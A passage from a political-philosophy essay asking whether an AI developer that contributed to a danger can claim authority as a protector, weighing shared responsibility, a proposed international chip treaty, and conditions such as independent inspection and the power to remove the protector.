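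Good performance can therefore outweigh a bad origin, at least on Williams's view and probably on Raz's, if the wrong has stopped and its victims can get redress. If the protector is still creating the danger, good protection cannot make up for it, because creating the danger is part of the protector's performance. The fire chief could not excuse this year's arson by putting out the fires quickly.

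### An AI developer among several

AI developers do not claim to govern the public, but a developer that calls its rivals too reckless to train powerful models may want a say in what those rivals can do. A company can choose its own customers without any right to rule, but it would need such a right to forbid others from building a competing product.

A developer's claim that the danger would have arrived anyway is harder to judge when several developers contribute to the danger. Suppose three developers release similar models, and attacks using them cost the public 90 a year. If any one developer had stayed out, the attacks would have cost 85, because criminals would have used the other two models. If all three had stayed out, they would have cost nothing. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 5, but those contributions add up to 15, while the three together caused a loss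 of 90.

Now suppose one of the three also makes defensive tools that prevent losses of 20. The tools more than offset the 5 it added, but only two thirds of its equal share of the total, which is 30. The equal share is a better measure of what the developers owe, because otherwise every member of a large enough group could escape responsibility by pointing to the others. The 5 it added is more useful for deciding whether one developer should leave the industry, since its departure would hardly reduce the danger.

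The developer is also less clearly in the wrong than the fire brigade. Its models are legal and useful, and it may have been more careful than its rivals. But it put people at risk, including people who never used its products or agreed to the danger. How wrong that was depends on how large the risk was and what the developer could have done to reduce it.

Being a good protector would not give a developer a right to govern, even if it had done nothing wrong. On Raz's view, a hospital should probably follow the developer's instructions for repairing a software flaw that the developer understands better than anyone else, but this would not give the developer authority over who else may train a model. The developer can meet a duty to repair harm without requiring anyone's obedience, by telling software makers about the flaws it finds, giving away defensive tools and compensating victims.

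### Predictable law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superhuman AI, argued in 2026 that dealing with the danger requires law and that private violence would be useless. In a well-run state, he wrote, force comes from a few known sources, and people can learn the rules and avoid it. He accepted that such laws can be unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. But he thought most people were right to see a moral difference between this and banditry.

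He wants an international treaty that would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under supervision. The participating countries would warn everyone that, if diplomacy failed, they would destroy a secret data center with conventional weapons. He thinks a company and its customers can usually settle a product's risks between themselves, but superhuman AI could kill people on the other side of the world who never bought anything. He also argues that stopping one company would not help, because the others would carry on.

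A private protector cannot offer this kind of predictability on its own. A developer that restricts its most dangerous model this year can sell it to anyone next year, and the people at risk have no say in the change. But predictability is not enough to distinguish law from a racket. Many gangs in Medellín charge a regular weekly fee, and a shopkeeper who pays it may know how to stay out of trouble. Law is better than a racket if it also binds the people who enforce it and lets others challenge their decisions.

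Yudkowsky's treaty would face a version of the racketeering objection. He expects the United States and China to help enforce it, and their companies have done much to create the danger. A country that never signed could ask why it should obey them. They might answer that they were only defending themselves and did not claim to govern anyone. If a secret data center really threatened everyone's lives, self-defense could be a good reason to destroy it. But self-defense would not give them a right to run the country where they found it, and it would be a poor excuse if they let their own companies continue the same work.

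### What would make the protection acceptable

A protector that helped create a danger may know more about it than anyone else, so excluding the protector completely could leave people worse off. Before relying on the protector, they need an independent inspector, whom it cannot dismiss or silence, to find out how large the danger is and where it comes from. The town with 30 fires needed an arson investigator who did not work for the chief. Williams thought liberals valued free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether the state is meeting the demand for justification.

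A protector's demands also need a limit. People should not have to pay for protection from danger that the protector wrongfully added, so the town should pay for 10 fires, not 30. The limit has to cover more than money, because a protector may ask for a monopoly, emergency powers or immunity from lawsuits. Suppose a developer offers hospitals free protection from cyberattacks in return for a ban on its competitors. The hospitals would pay nothing at first, but everyone who later bought AI from the only remaining seller might pay a great deal. A fair price for such powers is hard to calculate, so it may be more practical to let them expire after a year unless a legislature renews them. European parliaments controlled military budgets in much the same way.

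People also need to be able to refuse the protection or remove the protector. A homeowner can decline fire insurance, but nobody can individually decline protection from an epidemic or a missile, so for dangers that everyone shares, people must rely mainly on the power to remove the protector. That power is of little use without a replacement. A town with only one fire brigade, or a government with only one supplier of military AI, may vote to dismiss that protector and then find that it cannot manage without it. Such a government would need a second supplier, its own staff who understood the system, and police and soldiers who did not depend on the protector.

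Simmons would still deny that a protector meeting these conditions had a right to rule people who never agreed to it. But those people could at least remove it if it began to add to the danger. That power matters because without it, the protector can dismiss the inspector and charge more for protection whenever it likes.
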